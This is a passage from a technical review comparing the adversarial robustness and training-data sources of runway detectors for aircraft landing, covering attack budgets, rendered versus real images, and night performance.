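Lébé and colleagues' results at a larger budget give a rough test of this explanation. Under the position attack, SSD still had an mAP@50 of 7.0% on KITTI at a budget of 3.0, compared with 1.6% on LARD at 1.0. For each car to get 1.0 from a budget of 3.0, nine cars would have to share it, and most street scenes contain fewer. The number of objects is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference for the position attack. It might do so for the vanishing attack, since SSD fell to 1.6% on KITTI at a budget of 3.0, well below its 16.0% on LARD at 1.0.

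Rendering is another possible cause. KITTI's images come from real cameras, which add random noise, so a detector trained on them has to learn to ignore it. Even noise of one grey level per value is about seven times as large as the attack budget. Rendered images have no sensor noise, so a runway detector trained on them may never learn to ignore such small changes. Resistance to random noise gives only limited protection against an attack, so rendering probably matters less than size, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

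Two experiments would help test the effect of object size. The first is to split Lébé and colleagues' LARD results by distance, which would vary runway size while keeping the detector, renderer and class the same. Bougacha and colleagues plan such a breakdown for clean images. The second is to shrink KITTI images and place them on a larger background, which would make the cars as small as distant runways.

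### Training on one image source or five

Bougacha and colleagues released eleven YOLOv11 models that show how much the training source matters on clean images. They trained five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources.

The model trained on all five sources had the highest average score, and no model trained on four beat it on the full test set. X-Plane was clearly the worst single source. The model trained on it did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on every other source, and Bougacha and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to X-Plane's three-dimensional runway models and textures. Google Earth was the best single source. It combines satellite photographs with three-dimensional buildings and terrain, so its images partly resemble both those from the simulators and those from ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which drape satellite images over the ground.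 Models trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps worked reasonably well on each other's images and less well on Google Earth and Flight Simulator.

The model trained on all five sources may have done better partly because it had about five times as many images as each single-source model. But the number of images can't explain why the model trained on X-Plane did so much worse than the other single-source models.

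These scores measure generalisation between sources, which is a different property from resistance to attack. A simple linear detector shows why. Let its score be *w*·*x*, where *x* is the image and *w* the weights, and suppose the score has to fall by 1 before the runway disappears. If two renderings of the same scene differ by *s*, then

change between renderings = *w*·*s*, largest change under attack = ε‖*w*‖₂

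A detector with *w*·*s* = 0 gives the same score for both renderings, however large its weights are, but if ‖*w*‖₂ is 5, an attack with a budget of 0.2 still hides the runway. A detector with ‖*w*‖₂ = 0.5 withstands every attack with a budget of 1.0 but can still lose the runway when the rendering changes. Two renderings that differ by 10 grey levels at every value are about 70 apart in the ℓ2 norm, which could change the score by up to 35, and a twentieth of that would be enough to lose the runway.

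Training on several image sources might still help against attacks if it stops a detector from relying on textures that only one renderer produces. It is not enough by itself, because Lébé and colleagues trained a standard SSD on LARD v2's mixture of sources, and it fell to 1.6%.

No published comparison of runway detectors appears to test whether the source of the training images affects resistance to attack. Bougacha and colleagues did not attack their models, and Lébé and colleagues did not vary the image source. Someone could easily test this by running the same white-box attack, with the same budget and test images, on all eleven public YOLOv11 models. A fair comparison would also need a five-source model trained on as few images as the single-source models.

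### From rendered images to real ones

A developer also needs to know whether robustness learned from synthetic images carries over to real ones. Of these attack experiments, only the Lancaster study by Li and colleagues used both. Their full model's error was 6.8 percentage points higher on real images than on synthetic ones without an attack, and 7.6 points higher under attack. In relative terms, the attacks raised the error by about 10% on both sets, so the wider gap doesn't by itself show that real images are easier to attack.

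The comparison of model components is more encouraging. All the runway training images were synthetic, yet adversarial training lowered the error on real images by 16.4 to 21.2 points, nearly as much as on synthetic ones. This suggests that the defence carries over almost completely to real footage, but the evidence is weak because there were only 103 real images and the strength of the attacks is unknown. The real images also show different approaches from the synthetic ones, so rendering may not be the only cause of the 6.8-point gap.

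Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, give a better measure of the gap on clean images. They took a Faster R-CNN detector pretrained on COCO's everyday photographs and trained it further on 1,000 real images from 19 airports, 10,000 X-Plane 12 images from 199 airports, or both. They tested it on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports.

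They compared three ways of combining the two kinds of image. The first draws at random from the combined set. The second puts equal numbers of real and synthetic images in every training step. The third, CARE, does the same and adds a loss that pulls the network's features for real and synthetic runways together:

L = L_detection + 0.1 · L_alignment

Li and colleagues' loss for clean and attacked images has the same aim. The table shows average precision (%) on real images, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Most of these thresholds are stricter than 0.5, so the values are lower than mAP@50 would be.

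| Training images | Day, daytime synthetic images only | Day, half of synthetic images at night | Night, half of synthetic images at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, drawn at random | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, with CARE | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Synthetic images alone worked as well as real ones in daylight, and combining them added about five to nine points. The synthetic set had ten times as many images and airports, so this result doesn't show that a rendered image is as useful as a photograph. Chigot and colleagues also suggest that earlier training on photographs helped the synthetic-only detector. The differences between the three ways of mixing are small for a test of 200 images.

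The result is also a reason for caution about X-Plane's poor performance in LARD v2, where Bougacha and colleagues tested their X-Plane model on other renderings. A detector that fails on Bing Maps images may still work on real camera images. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different detectors and image sets. But ranking sources only by tests on renderings could mislead a developer working on real landings.

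At night, the detector trained on real images fell to 15.2%, because its training images showed only daytime runways. All the detectors trained with synthetic night images reached at least 42%. Chigot and colleagues do not report how a detector trained on synthetic daytime images alone performs at night, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the night scenes and how much from the greater variety of airports.

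They call this robustness, but they did not attack any of the detectors. Small perturbations could have different effects in night scenes. By day, a distant runway may differ from the grass by only a few grey levels, while at night its lights can be nearly white against black. Erasing one fully white pixel from a black background takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √3, or about 1.7. An attacker limited to a norm of 1.0 could not erase the lights and would have to exploit some other weakness in the network.
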